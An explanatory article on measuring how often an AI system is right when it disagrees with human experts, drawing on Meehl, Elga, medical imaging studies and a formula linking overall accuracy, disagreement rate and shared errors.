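# How often AI is right when it contradicts human experts, and how to measure it

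## What it means to ask who is right when AI and experts disagree

Disagreement-conditional accuracy is the share of cases in which an AI system is right, counted only among cases where it and human experts give different answers. Overall accuracy is the share of all cases in which a judge (an AI, an expert or a panel) is right. Overall accuracy is a reasonable figure for someone who plans to run the system on everything, but it is a poor guide for a doctor whose colleague has found no fracture on an X-ray where the software has marked one, because this X-ray, unlike most, has conflicting readings.

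The idea predates current AI. The psychologist Paul Meehl raised it in the 1950s when comparing clinicians with statistical formulas, and the philosopher Adam Elga used it in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) to define an equally reliable adviser.

### A count of 1,000 cases

Suppose a panel of experts and an AI system answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. The panel is right in 970 cases and the AI in 950. They give different answers in 60 cases, a disagreement rate of 6%. Because each question has only two possible answers, these three numbers determine how many cases both got right, only the panel got right, only the AI got right, and both got wrong.

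| | Experts right | Experts wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 930 | 20 | 950 |
| AI wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

Only the experts are right in 40 cases, and only the AI is right in 20. The AI is therefore right in 20 of its 60 disagreements with this panel, or one third, even though its overall accuracy is 95%.

Looking only at the disagreements removes nearly all of the AI's correct answers and keeps most of its mistakes. Of its 950 correct answers, 20 (about 2%) contradicted the panel, compared with 40 of its 50 mistakes (80%).

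In the remaining 10 cases, the AI and the experts give the same wrong answer. These shared errors don't appear as disagreements, but if their number changes while the two overall accuracies stay fixed, the share of disagreements in which the AI is right also changes, according to a short formula.

In real data, unlike in the example, the AI can be right in most disagreements. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled 10 datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks that ranged from dermatologists diagnosing skin lesions to people trying to spot deepfake videos. The AI was right in 77% of cases. In 21% of cases the AI was right and the person wrong, and in 13% the reverse, so the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements. By subtraction, both were right in roughly 56% of cases and both wrong in 10%. This AI was much less accurate than the 95% AI in the example,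 but it did far better in disagreements because it was compared with a single person who was right about 69% of the time, rather than a panel that was right 97% of the time. Disagreement-conditional accuracy therefore depends on both the AI and the judges it is compared with, and a figure from one pairing can't be assumed to hold for another.

### AI right, experts right, or neither

When an AI and an expert disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, but when a question has three or more possible answers, both can be wrong.

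*Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* (Adam, Agai and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, rated how likely it was that flaws in method had skewed the results of 128 published studies. The possible ratings were low, probably low, probably high and high. Of 1,007 ratings, 85 fell on the opposite half of the scale from the consensus of two human reviewers. A subject expert reviewed those 85 and sided with the humans in 40 cases and with the model in 26, and chose a rating in between for the other 19.

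On the definition used here, the model was right in 26 of 85 disagreements, or 31%. Leaving out the 19 in-between rulings raises that to 39%. Adam and colleagues also gave each in-between ruling to whichever side had the correct half of the scale, which raises the model's score to 45%. All three figures are calculated correctly, but readers need to know the rule behind each one to interpret it. The experts were right in 47% of these disagreements, not the 69% you would get by subtracting the AI's score from 100%.

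Diagnosis usually has many possible answers as well. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians' first diagnoses differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. After seeing the AI's diagnosis, they switched to it in 395 of those cases and were correct in 379, so the AI was right in at least 76% of the disagreements. They rejected it in the other 104 and were correct in only 33, so the AI could have been right in as many as 90% of the disagreements. In 14 of those 104 cases, the clinician chose a third diagnosis.

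### Why disagreements are unusual cases

Some disagreements arise because the case is hard. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) asked legal experts whether passages from French court decisions applied a given article of the Civil Code without naming it. The two main annotators disagreed on 339 of 1,015 passages. Most of these disputes ended in a ruling of "no", so the disputed passages made up 56% of all the passages where a false positive (wrongly finding that the article was applied) was possible. They accounted for two thirds of the false positives from the best combination of models, which therefore made this error somewhat more often where trained lawyers disagreed.

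Other disagreements are plain AI mistakes on cases that no expert finds difficult. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial product on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones brittle. The software marked a fracture on an unbroken thigh bone at a growth plate, where growing bone has a normal gap. None of the seven radiologists in the study saw a fracture there.

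Some disagreements are due to expert mistakes. On another X-ray in the same study, the software correctly marked a fresh fracture near the hip that five of the seven radiologists missed.

The mixture varies from task to task, and within a task it can also vary with the direction of disagreement, meaning which side says yes and which says no. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, consultant radiologists and the AI conflicted in 319 readings, and overall the AI was right in 174 of them (55%). It was right in 157 of the 236 readings (67%) where it reported cancer and the consultant did not, but in only 17 of the 83 (20%) where the consultant reported cancer and it did not. Direction doesn't always matter this much. When most of the radiologists contradicted the software on the brittle-bone X-rays, the software was right in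 3 of the 27 cases (11%) where it alone reported a fracture and in 7 of the 59 (12%) where only the radiologists did.

### The steps of a measurement

Measuring who is right requires first defining "the experts" as an expert consensus, which is the answer of a defined group of experts under a stated rule. Pauling and colleagues required agreement among at least five of their seven radiologists. That majority contradicted the software 86 times and was right 76 times, so the AI was right in 12% of these disagreements. The choice of group can change the result considerably. In the Singapore study, the AI was right in 55% of its disagreements with consultants and 67% of those with junior residents.

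Studies also need a rule for what counts as a contradiction. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* used a strict one, counting a conflict whenever the AI and the radiology report differed on the presence, number, size or location of nodules. They conflicted in 546 of 650 examinations, but only 340 of those conflicts involved a nodule that required action.

The next step is to choose cases that resemble the ones in which someone will later use the figure, above all in their base rate, which is how common the condition or claim is. Pauling and colleagues drew on a specialist clinic, where 65 of 107 examinations showed a fracture, and an ordinary group of children would show far fewer. The base rate matters because it affects how many disagreements fall in each direction. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of blood clots in the lung, reports that radiologists disagreed with the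 AI on 15.9% of the scans it had flagged and only 2.8% of the scans it had cleared. At those rates, an AI that flags 100 of every 1,000 scans would still produce more disagreements over cleared scans (about 25) than over flagged ones (about 16).

Then someone has to establish the truth. Ground truth is the correct answer to a case, whether or not anyone knows it, and a reference standard is the procedure a study uses to decide what that answer was, such as a biopsy, a later outcome or a fresh panel. Many papers use "ground truth" for both. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) advises against this because the phrase suggests certainty about labels that may well be wrong. Pauling and colleagues' "ground truth", for instance, was the joint opinion of two consultants, who could see earlier images and clinical details that the seven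 readers lacked. Radiology journals and societies largely recognise the problem, and 13 of the 16 publications reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* ask researchers to define the reference standard or describe how they labelled the cases.

The reference standard is often an adjudicator, a person or panel that decides afterward which side of a disagreement was right. In the lung nodule study, a thoracic radiologist reviewed the discrepancies and sided with the original reports in all but two examinations. The AI may have been nearly always wrong, or one radiologist may tend to see what another saw, and the verdicts alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

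Data from Berger and colleagues suggest how unreliable a single extra judge can be. When a person and the AI disagreed, a second person judged the case independently. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but also in 53% of those where it was wrong. An investigator who took these verdicts as the truth would have concluded that the AI was right in about 64% of disagreements. That is close to the real figure of 62%, but only because the errors in the two directions roughly cancelled. Well over a third of the individual verdicts would have been wrong. Many of these people were not specialists, and a good panel should do better.

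Some studies send only the disagreements to an adjudicator. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, a study in the Welsh health service, treated the original diagnosis as correct wherever the AI agreed with it and had at least two expert pathologists review the rest. This saves a great deal of work but leaves every shared error uncorrected. In the 1,000-case example, this method would count the 10 shared errors as correct, so the AI would appear to be right in 960 cases and the panel in 980. The AI would still be right in 20 of the 60 disagreements.

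A harder problem is selective outcomes, where the truth is learned only for some cases, depending on what was decided about them. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a company that wanted to compare an AI with its human loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan and the AI predicted default, the company could check the repayment record to see who was right. It could not score cases where the officer had refused a loan the AI would have approved, because there was no loan to repay.

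The next step is to count, for each direction of disagreement, how often the AI was right, the experts were right, or neither was. These counts should appear next to the percentage because disagreements are often few. In the fracture study, the software was right in 10 of 86 disagreements, which is compatible with a long-run share from about 6% to 20%. That range assumes the 86 disagreements were independent, but many came from the same children.

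The last step is to apply the result to a new disagreement, using the count that fits it most closely. Someone facing a consultant who reports cancer and an AI that does not should start from the Singapore study's 17 in 83 rather than the 55%. The same care applies to an override, in which a person sets aside the recommendation of an algorithm or formula. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied performed worse than an algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, while the other 10% performed better. An average over all the judges would be a bad basis for deciding whether to trust an override by one of that 10%.

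## The argument for judging AI by its disagreements, and the objections

The argument for using disagreement-conditional accuracy has four steps:

1. Someone has to choose between following an AI and following experts only when their answers differ.
2. The cases in which the answers differ are not a random sample, because a disagreement requires at least one side to be wrong.
3. A rate in a selected group of cases can be very different from the rate in all cases.
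4. So the figure that should guide the choice is how often the AI is right within that group.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives a typical example of a doctor having to choose between their own judgment and an AI's. An endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst on ultrasound, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's output could lead to unnecessary care, while overriding it could delay cancer treatment and leave the doctor liable. If the AI had also found nothing suspicious, both might still have been wrong, but the doctor would not have had to choose between them.

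Some clinicians say they don't have to choose between formulas and their own judgment because they use both. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) reply that this works in research but not in a single decision. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school can't both admit and reject the applicant.

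The first three steps are hard to dispute, and the 1,000-case example shows how far an AI's overall accuracy (95%) can differ from its accuracy when it disagrees with experts (one third). The conclusion is easier to attack because it assumes that someone can measure accuracy in disagreements, that disagreements are the right cases to look at, and that being right is what matters.

### Meehl and the broken leg

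In his 1957 paper *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, Paul Meehl asked what to do when a formula predicts one outcome for a patient and the clinician predicts another. By then about 20 studies had compared the two methods, and the formulas had almost always been at least as accurate overall. Clinicians could still say they knew when a formula was about to be wrong.

Meehl agreed that this sometimes happens. In his best-known example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the professor broke a thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Meehl pointed to four features that make it safe to override the formula here: anyone can check that the leg is broken, a broken leg almost always keeps people from going out, it does so more or less regardless of what else is true of them, and the prediction doesn't depend on any disputed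 theory. A clinician who overrides a formula because of an impression from an interview is in a much weaker position because, as Grove and Meehl point out, the clinician is usually unsure both of the fact and of how closely it is linked to the outcome.

Meehl proposed that clinicians record their confidence in their predictions, so that researchers could later check when they were right to contradict the formula. This amounts to measuring how often each side is right when they disagree, at each level of clinician confidence.

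Grove and Meehl also point out that a clinician and a formula are right equally often wherever they make the same prediction, so any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were usually right when they contradicted the formula, they would be more accurate overall. In a review of 136 studies, Grove and Meehl found that humans were rarely more accurate than mechanical methods, even though the humans had more information in most of the studies. Mechanical methods did better in 64 studies, humans did better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A gap such as 60% against 50% counted as doing better.

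Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians tend to be wrong when they override the mechanical method. That follows for the 64 studies where the mechanical method won, but the 64 near-ties are also consistent with clinicians being right about half the time when they contradicted it.

They also recognise that not every disagreement is an attempt to spot a broken leg. Often the clinician has no special fact in mind and has just weighed the same information differently, or less consistently. A few good overrides could then be lost among many bad contradictions. To see how, suppose that a clinician contradicts a formula on 100 yes-or-no predictions. In 15 of them she has noticed something like a broken leg, and she is right in 12. In the other 85 she has only weighed the facts differently, and she is right in 30. Four policies would give these results:

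| Policy for the 100 disagreements | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always follow the clinician | 42 |
| Always follow the formula | 58 |
| Follow the formula except in the 15 broken-leg cases | 67 |
| Follow the clinician except in the 15 broken-leg cases | 33 |

The overall figure of 42% is a good reason to prefer the formula if you know nothing else about the disagreement, but it is not a good reason to reject the broken-leg overrides. If the clinician stopped making those overrides and changed nothing else, she would get the worst of the four results. Grove and Meehl suggest that, if research confirmed this pattern, clinicians should still override formulas occasionally but set a high threshold for doing so. In 1996 they knew of no study testing the idea, but researchers have since measured overrides directly, as Angelova and colleagues did with bail judges.

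### Elga on advisers who disagree

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga asks how far you should change your mind when an adviser with the same evidence reaches the opposite conclusion. Philosophers usually call someone your epistemic peer if they match you in things like intelligence, thoroughness and familiarity with the evidence. Elga instead says that you count a friend as a peer on a question if you think the two of you are equally likely to be mistaken, supposing you disagree about it.

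His reason is that you might think a friend extremely clever and well informed, yet still expect her to be the one who is wrong when you disagree. It would be odd to call her your peer on that question. By the same standard, the AI in the 1,000-case example is not a peer of the panel, because the panel is twice as likely to be right when they disagree, even though the AI's overall accuracy is only two percentage points lower.

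Elga calls his position the equal weight view. On the simplest version, you should think it 50% likely that you are right when a peer disagrees with you. He refines this to account for what you may learn about the circumstances of the disagreement. Suppose you know that your friend, unlike you, can't think straight in hot weather, and before considering the question you were 80% confident that she would be the mistaken one in any disagreement on a hot day. If you then disagree on a hot day, you should be 80% confident that she is mistaken, because what you know about her thinking in hot weather is more specific than what you know about her general ability.

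Under the refined rule, your confidence that you are right should equal the confidence you would have had before thinking the question through and hearing your adviser's view, had you known what you now know about the circumstances. The rule applies to advisers who are better or worse judges than you, as well as to peers.

Elga uses the rule to answer an objection based on an example from the philosopher David Christensen. You and a friend each calculate how to divide the bill for a modest dinner. Your answer is $28 and hers is $280. Even if you have always regarded her as your equal at arithmetic, it seems wrong to give her answer a 50% chance of being right. Elga agrees, because the circumstances of the disagreement include your finding her answer absurd. Before doing the sum, you would probably have said that if you disagreed and found her answer absurd, you were much more likely to be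 right.

But if you learn that she finds your answer just as absurd, and that each of you has had to concede about half the time in many past disagreements like this, you should go back to 50%. Likewise, when an expert finds an AI's answer ridiculous, that reaction is evidence against the AI, but its strength depends on how often the expert turned out to be right in earlier disagreements that provoked the same reaction.

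The circumstances of a disagreement can include how much coffee each person drank, how confident each felt, and whether the sum involved carrying many ones. They exclude the full chain of reasoning behind your own answer, because you can't take it into account without working through the disputed question again.

Wilson (2009), in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, objects that the refined rule has nothing to do with equal weight. It only requires updating on new evidence in the ordinary way, so someone who started out believing that a certain adviser is always wrong could follow it perfectly. The equal weight comes entirely from the definition of a peer. Someone evaluating an AI can therefore use the rule to decide what kind of number they need, but they have to get the number itself from data.

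Wilson also criticizes averaging, which he thinks the equal weight view requires when peers give different probabilities. Suppose two people know that a coin is either fair or certain to land heads. One thinks there is an 80% chance that it isn't fair, and the other thinks there is a 20% chance. They then see it land heads. If they average their probabilities before accounting for the toss, they end up at 67%. If they account for the toss first, they end up at 61%. The result depends on the order in which they learn things, which it shouldn't. This is a problem for someone who averages a doctor's probability with an AI's, but not for someone who counts how often each was right when they gave different answers.

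Other philosophers reject the equal weight view. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that able philosophers disagree about it, so its supporters should, on their own view, have limited confidence in it. The case for disagreement-conditional accuracy can survive this objection because it needs Elga's point that an adviser's reliability in a disagreement can differ from her general reliability, but doesn't require giving both sides equal weight.

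### Why comparing answers is not enough

Elga's main argument for the equal weight view also shows why a record of disagreements doesn't establish who was right. Suppose you and a friend judge many horse races, initially thinking you are equally good at it, and then compare your answers without learning which horses won. If you were entitled to be 70% confident that you were right in each disagreement, then after 100 disagreements you could expect to have been right in about 70. You could then conclude that you were the better judge without checking any results.

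Elga calls this absurd and compares it to deciding that your colour vision is reliable because every wall that looks red to you is, as far as you can see, red. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping. It would be illegitimate even if you were the better judge, because comparing your judgments with your friend's would give you no evidence of that. For the same reason, you can't use the comparison to conclude that your friend is better.

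The same mistake is easy to make with AI. A hospital that compares an AI with its radiologists on 1,000 scans and finds 60 disagreements has learned only how often they disagree. The AI could have been right in all 60 cases or in none. Radiologists who assume they were right will count all 60 as false alarms or misses by the AI, while a company selling the software could count them as errors by the radiologists.

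Outside information, such as how common a disease is, can help in judging an AI's answers. If one in a hundred people in a population has cancer and an AI reports it in a third of their scans, most of those reports must be wrong. But this requires knowing the base rate, which someone had to establish in another way.

Elga acknowledges that independent information isn't always available. If a friend disagrees with you about 5,243,324 × 922, you can judge how reliable she is from her training and her record on other calculations. In his contrasting example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and also about rights, souls and most other questions that bear on it. Ann thinks Beth is usually wrong on these questions, but if Ann sets aside her own views on them, she has no way to assess Beth's judgment. Evaluating an AI can run into the same difficulty if experts are divided into schools of thought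 and any adjudicator would have to come from one of them. The result would then depend partly on the adjudicator's school.

### "Overall accuracy is the only figure we have"

Someone deciding whether to trust an AI will often find a published figure for its overall accuracy but none for how often it is right when it disagrees with experts. Insisting on the second figure may seem pointless if nobody has measured it.

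Overall accuracies are still partly useful, because Grove and Meehl's arithmetic means that on yes-or-no questions, the side that is more accurate overall must also be right in more of the disagreements. This comparison requires both sides' accuracies, measured on the same cases. Grove and Meehl excluded studies in which the two methods predicted outcomes for different people, since one group might have been easier to predict. They also excluded some comparisons in which clinicians could decline to make a prediction but the formula couldn't, because the clinicians could have avoided the hardest cases.

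Collecting better data may also be easier than it sounds. Grove and Meehl argue that because a clinic already makes predictions every day, it only needs a supervised clerk or a first-year trainee to tally hits and misses until a few hundred cases have built up. That is realistic where the outcome becomes known anyway, as when a student graduates or drops out. It is much less realistic for a scan that both the AI and the radiologist might have misread, because someone has to arrange a biopsy or a review to find out. The objection therefore has some force where the truth is hard to establish, and overall accuracy is a reasonable stopgap in those cases, but it is not a reason to avoid checking disagreements when that is feasible.

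### "Any case belongs to many groups"

A scan on which the AI and an expert disagree is also a scan from a certain hospital, of a patient of a certain age, taken on a certain machine. The AI will have a different accuracy in each of these groups of scans, so it may seem arbitrary to judge it by the group of disagreements. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem.

Grove and Meehl illustrate the problem of choosing a comparison group with Meehl's own chance of dying within a year. An insurer could start with the death rate for white men aged 75. It would raise the estimate on learning that he had a damaged heart valve, lower it because he walked five miles a day and had quit smoking, and raise it again for an enlarged heart chamber. Each figure is correct for the group it describes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest group that contains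 enough cases for a stable estimate. Grove and Meehl find this incomplete because stability is a matter of degree, and no exact size makes a group large enough.

Disagreements are still a good place to begin, because it matters whether you follow the AI or the experts only when they differ. Most other groups of cases, such as patients over 70, also include cases where they agree. If agreements are common, the AI's accuracy among patients over 70 will mostly reflect cases where nobody has to choose between the AI and the experts.

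Cases can be divided more finely than by whether the AI and the expert disagreed, but smaller groups give less precise estimates. In the Singapore mammography study, separating the two directions of disagreement was clearly worthwhile, but going much further would not have been. In one direction, the AI was right in 17 of 83 disagreements, which is compatible with a long-run rate of about 13% to 30%. A subgroup of eight disagreements in which the AI was right twice would be compatible with a rate of about 7% to 59%. The number of subgroups also grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no facts about a case define 1,024 of them.

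Grove and Meehl use a story to answer the objection that group statistics don't apply to a unique patient. A prisoner has to play Russian roulette once and can choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one with one bullet and the other with five. Nobody would say the choice doesn't matter because the prisoner will play only once.

### "Shared errors may do more harm"

Judging AI only by its disagreements leaves out the errors it shares with experts. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, argue that doctors should have to justify relying on an AI's agreement just as much as rejecting its advice. Two judges can reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. Rosenbacke, Melhus and Mckee (2024) use the term "false confirmation" for cases where an AI supports a doctor's mistake, and they consider such errors very hard to detect. Rosenbacke (2025)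 distinguishes them from two errors that occur when the doctor and the AI disagree, in which the doctor either ignores correct advice or abandons a correct judgment to follow incorrect advice. In both cases, the disagreement at least gives the doctor a reason to look again.

Such errors account for a third of the panel's mistakes in the 1,000-case example and more than two fifths of the AI's mistakes in the data that Berger and colleagues pooled.

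An AI could even get a perfect score on disagreements while being almost useless. If it copied the panel's answer in 999 of the 1,000 cases and correctly contradicted it in the other one, its disagreement-conditional accuracy would be 100%, but it would have left 29 of the panel's 30 mistakes in place.

This is a strong objection to using disagreement-conditional accuracy alone to decide whether an AI is worth having. That decision also requires knowing how often the AI corrects the experts and how often both are wrong. The objection doesn't apply to using the measure after a disagreement has occurred, because the AI and the experts can't both be wrong when they disagree on a yes-or-no question.

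### "Experts have reasons, not only a hit rate"

Some philosophers writing about medicine argue that it is a mistake to settle a disagreement by comparing the two sides' track records. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) describe a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of internal bleeding. A hypothetical AI system, whose recommendations are generally as good as clinicians', recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor prefers to monitor the patient without medication, because she can see that the patient is stable and the patient has told her about bad experiences with these drugs.

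Pozzi and colleagues criticise three general policies for such cases. Deferring to the AI puts too much emphasis on its accuracy and too little on what the doctor has learned from the patient. Official guidelines often require that humans be able to overrule an AI, but don't explain when they should. Asking a second doctor takes time, which a patient with a clot may not have, and could produce a third recommendation. Pozzi and colleagues would rather ask what the disagreement is about. The two sides may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or prioritise different values. Both may also be partly right, and the doctor might choose a short course of treatment that neither side had suggested.

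Some of this fits easily with Elga's rule, which takes into account the circumstances of a disagreement. One such circumstance is that the doctor has examined the patient while the AI has only the scan. Meehl's broken leg is an extreme case of this kind of advantage. The relevant figure is then how often doctors are right when they contradict the AI because of such information, which may well be higher than their figure for disagreements in general.

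Weatherson argues, more fundamentally, that the evidence still counts after both people have announced their conclusions, so opposing verdicts from equally good judges need not leave the matter at 50%. In his example, two people know that a basket contains two apples, two oranges and no other fruit, but one thinks there are four pieces of fruit and the other thinks there are five. The first person doesn't need to consult anyone's record, because the evidence settles the question. This seems right for anyone who can assess the evidence directly. A track record is most useful to people who can't, such as a patient, a hospital manager, or a doctor outside the specialty. It is also useful to the expert in the dispute, who may have assessed the evidence badly.

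An AI's reasons may also be unavailable. Jongsma and Sand value discussion between doctors because it lets doctors test each other's expertise, and they point out that this isn't possible with a system whose workings doctors can't inspect. Software that generates explanations may help, but Pozzi and colleagues cite evidence that it can also give users a false sense of justification. The track record matters more when explanations are missing or unreliable. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) argues that a history of humans and AI doing better together than either does alone is evidence that their joint process is reliable, and so helps to justify accepting its results. As in Elga's horse races, this history has to be based on outcomes that someone has checked.

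Disagreements about values are different because they may have no correct answer. Pozzi and colleagues themselves observe that accuracy is a less suitable standard for treatment recommendations than for diagnoses. But a dispute often has a factual part that can be separated from the rest. *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, by Pozzi and Jongsma, gives the example of a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from the heart or the stomach. The doctor suspects the stomach and would send the patient home, while the AI reports a high probability of a cardiac event and recommends admission. Which organ is responsible is a factual question that disagreement-conditional accuracy can help answer. Whether to admit the patient also depends on the patient's wishes, the number of free beds and the danger of missing a heart attack. Even if AI systems were right in only a third of disagreements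 like this one, that could be a good reason to admit the patient.

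## What overall accuracies reveal about disagreements

Grove and Meehl's arithmetic shows that, on yes-or-no questions, the side with the higher overall accuracy is right in more of the disagreements. A short formula uses the AI's accuracy, the experts' accuracy and the disagreement rate, all from the same cases, to give the exact share of disagreements in which each side is right.

### The formula for yes-or-no questions

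The AI's overall accuracy is *a*, the experts' is *h*, the disagreement rate is *d*, and the AI is right in a share *q* of disagreements.

1. The AI's correct answers are the cases both sides got right plus the cases only the AI got right. The experts' correct answers are the cases both sides got right plus the cases only the experts got right.
2. Subtracting *h* from *a* removes the cases both got right. What remains is the share of cases only the AI got right minus the share only the experts got right.
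3. Exactly one side is right in every disagreement, so those two shares add up to *d*.
4. Two numbers that add up to *d* and differ by *a* − *h* must be (*d* + *a* − *h*)/2 for the AI and (*d* − *a* + *h*)/2 for the experts. Dividing the AI's share by *d* gives:

*q* = 1/2 + (*a* − *h*)/(2*d*)

In the 1,000-case example, *a* is 0.95, *h* is 0.97 and *d* is 0.06. The second term is −0.02/0.12, or −1/6, so *q* is 1/3, which matches the count of 20 in 60.

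Agreements cancel out of the formula because the AI and the experts are then both right or both wrong. Statisticians have used this cancellation since 1947, when Quinn McNemar published a test for comparing two percentages measured on the same people. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) applies it to 161 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Before an extra course of treatment, 65 of them had a complete response, and afterward 75 did. The test leaves out the 139 patients whose status didn't change and compares the 16 who gained a response with the 6 who lost one. Those 16 are 73% of the 22 who changed, and the formula gives the same figure from the totals: 1/2 + 10/44. Testing whether an AI and a group of experts are equally accurate is therefore the same as testing whether the AI is right in half of their disagreements.

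### Why the AI's own accuracy says so little

An AI that is right 95% of the time will be wrong in most of its disagreements only if the experts are right more than 95% of the time on the same cases. Against weaker judges, the same AI will be right in most of them:

| Experts' accuracy (AI at 95%) | Possible disagreement rate | Share of disagreements in which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% to 25% | 80% to 100% |
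| 90% | 5% to 15% | 67% to 100% |
| 95% | up to 10% | 50% |
| 97% | 2% to 8% | 0% to 37.5% |
| 99% | 4% to 6% | 0% to 17% |

The middle column follows from the two accuracies. The disagreement rate is at least the gap between them, because only cases where the two sides disagree can make their accuracies differ. It is at most the sum of the two error rates, because at least one side is wrong in every disagreement. With accuracies of 95% and 97%, the disagreement rate is between 2% and 8%.

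The limit on *q* follows from the error rates alone. The less accurate side is right in the largest share of disagreements when the two sides share no errors, because it is then right every time the other side is wrong. So if an AI makes *k* times as many errors as the experts, it is right in at most one in *k* + 1 of their disagreements.

Sometimes this limit is low enough to show that the AI was usually wrong when it disagreed with the experts. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared how well several AI services and a group of radiologists detected bleeding inside the skull on the same CT scans. The AI services were right 90.11% of the time and made 338 errors, while the radiologists were right 99.53% of the time and made 16. The AI was therefore right in at most 16 of 354 disagreements, or 4.5%, which assumes that they shared none of these errors.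 But the radiologists had access to the AI's results when they wrote their conclusions. If the AI alerted a radiologist to a bleed that they would otherwise have missed, the case was no longer a disagreement. The 4.5% limit applies to the radiologists' final conclusions, and the AI might have done better against radiologists working alone.

When the two accuracies are closer together, you need the disagreement rate. Anyone with both sets of answers can count the disagreements without knowing which answers are correct. You also need precise accuracies. If a paper rounds both to the nearest whole percent, the gap between them can be off by almost one percentage point. That shifts *q* by up to 2 points if the disagreement rate is 25%, and up to 10 points if it is 5%.

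### How shared errors change the result

When the AI and the experts make the same error, it lowers both accuracies but produces no disagreement. If the accuracies stay the same, more shared errors therefore mean fewer disagreements, and the less accurate side is right in a smaller share of them.

Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases and the experts in 97%. If their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is wrong just as often when the experts are wrong as when they are right, both will be wrong in 0.3% of cases (10% of 3%). The table compares this with other amounts of overlap:

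| Both wrong | Only AI right | Only experts right | Disagreement rate | Share of disagreements in which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| 0.3% (independent errors) | 2.7% | 9.7% | 12.4% | 22% |
| 2.5% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 8% | 6% |
| 3% | 0% | 7% | 7% | 0% |

If an AI is 90% accurate and its errors are independent of the experts' errors, it corrects nine tenths of their mistakes. If it is equally accurate but it and the experts are both wrong in 2.5% of cases, it corrects only one sixth of their mistakes.

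Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) express this overlap as a correlation in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They study language models that check each other's work, but the arithmetic is the same for an AI and an expert. The rate of shared errors is the product of the two error rates plus an amount that is zero when the errors are independent and grows with their correlation. In their example, two judges have error rates of 10% and 5%. The judges make the same mistake in 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent and in 5% if all of the better judge's errors are shared. If the AI is the judge with the 10% error rate, it is right in 32% of disagreements in the first situation and in none in the second.

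In the table above, the rate of shared errors reaches 2.5% at a correlation of about 0.43. Correlations of roughly this size do occur. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues gave 3,957 questions to crowd workers and AI models. The tasks included spotting deceptive messages and deciding whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. They measured a correlation of 0.41 between whether the models were correct and whether committees of three workers were, compared with 0.60 between the two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of people and AI models trying to detect synthetic legal evidence, found correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models, and 0.66 to 0.84 between models.

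*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the errors of humans and language models were also positively correlated in forecasting, quite strongly on a forecasting benchmark and more modestly in predictions about social science studies. The researchers tried to reverse this with prompts, such as asking the model to take a contrarian view, but the correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

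A small mammography pilot, *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, found that the AI and the radiologists mostly did badly on different cases. Of 30 cases, the AI did badly on seven and most of the radiologists were wrong on six, but only one case was in both groups. Independent errors would overlap on 1.4 cases on average, so the result is consistent with independence, but 30 cases are far too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

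A moderate positive correlation seems a better default than independence, although much of this evidence comes from people who weren't specialists. Someone who assumes independence will usually overestimate how often the less accurate side is right when the two disagree.

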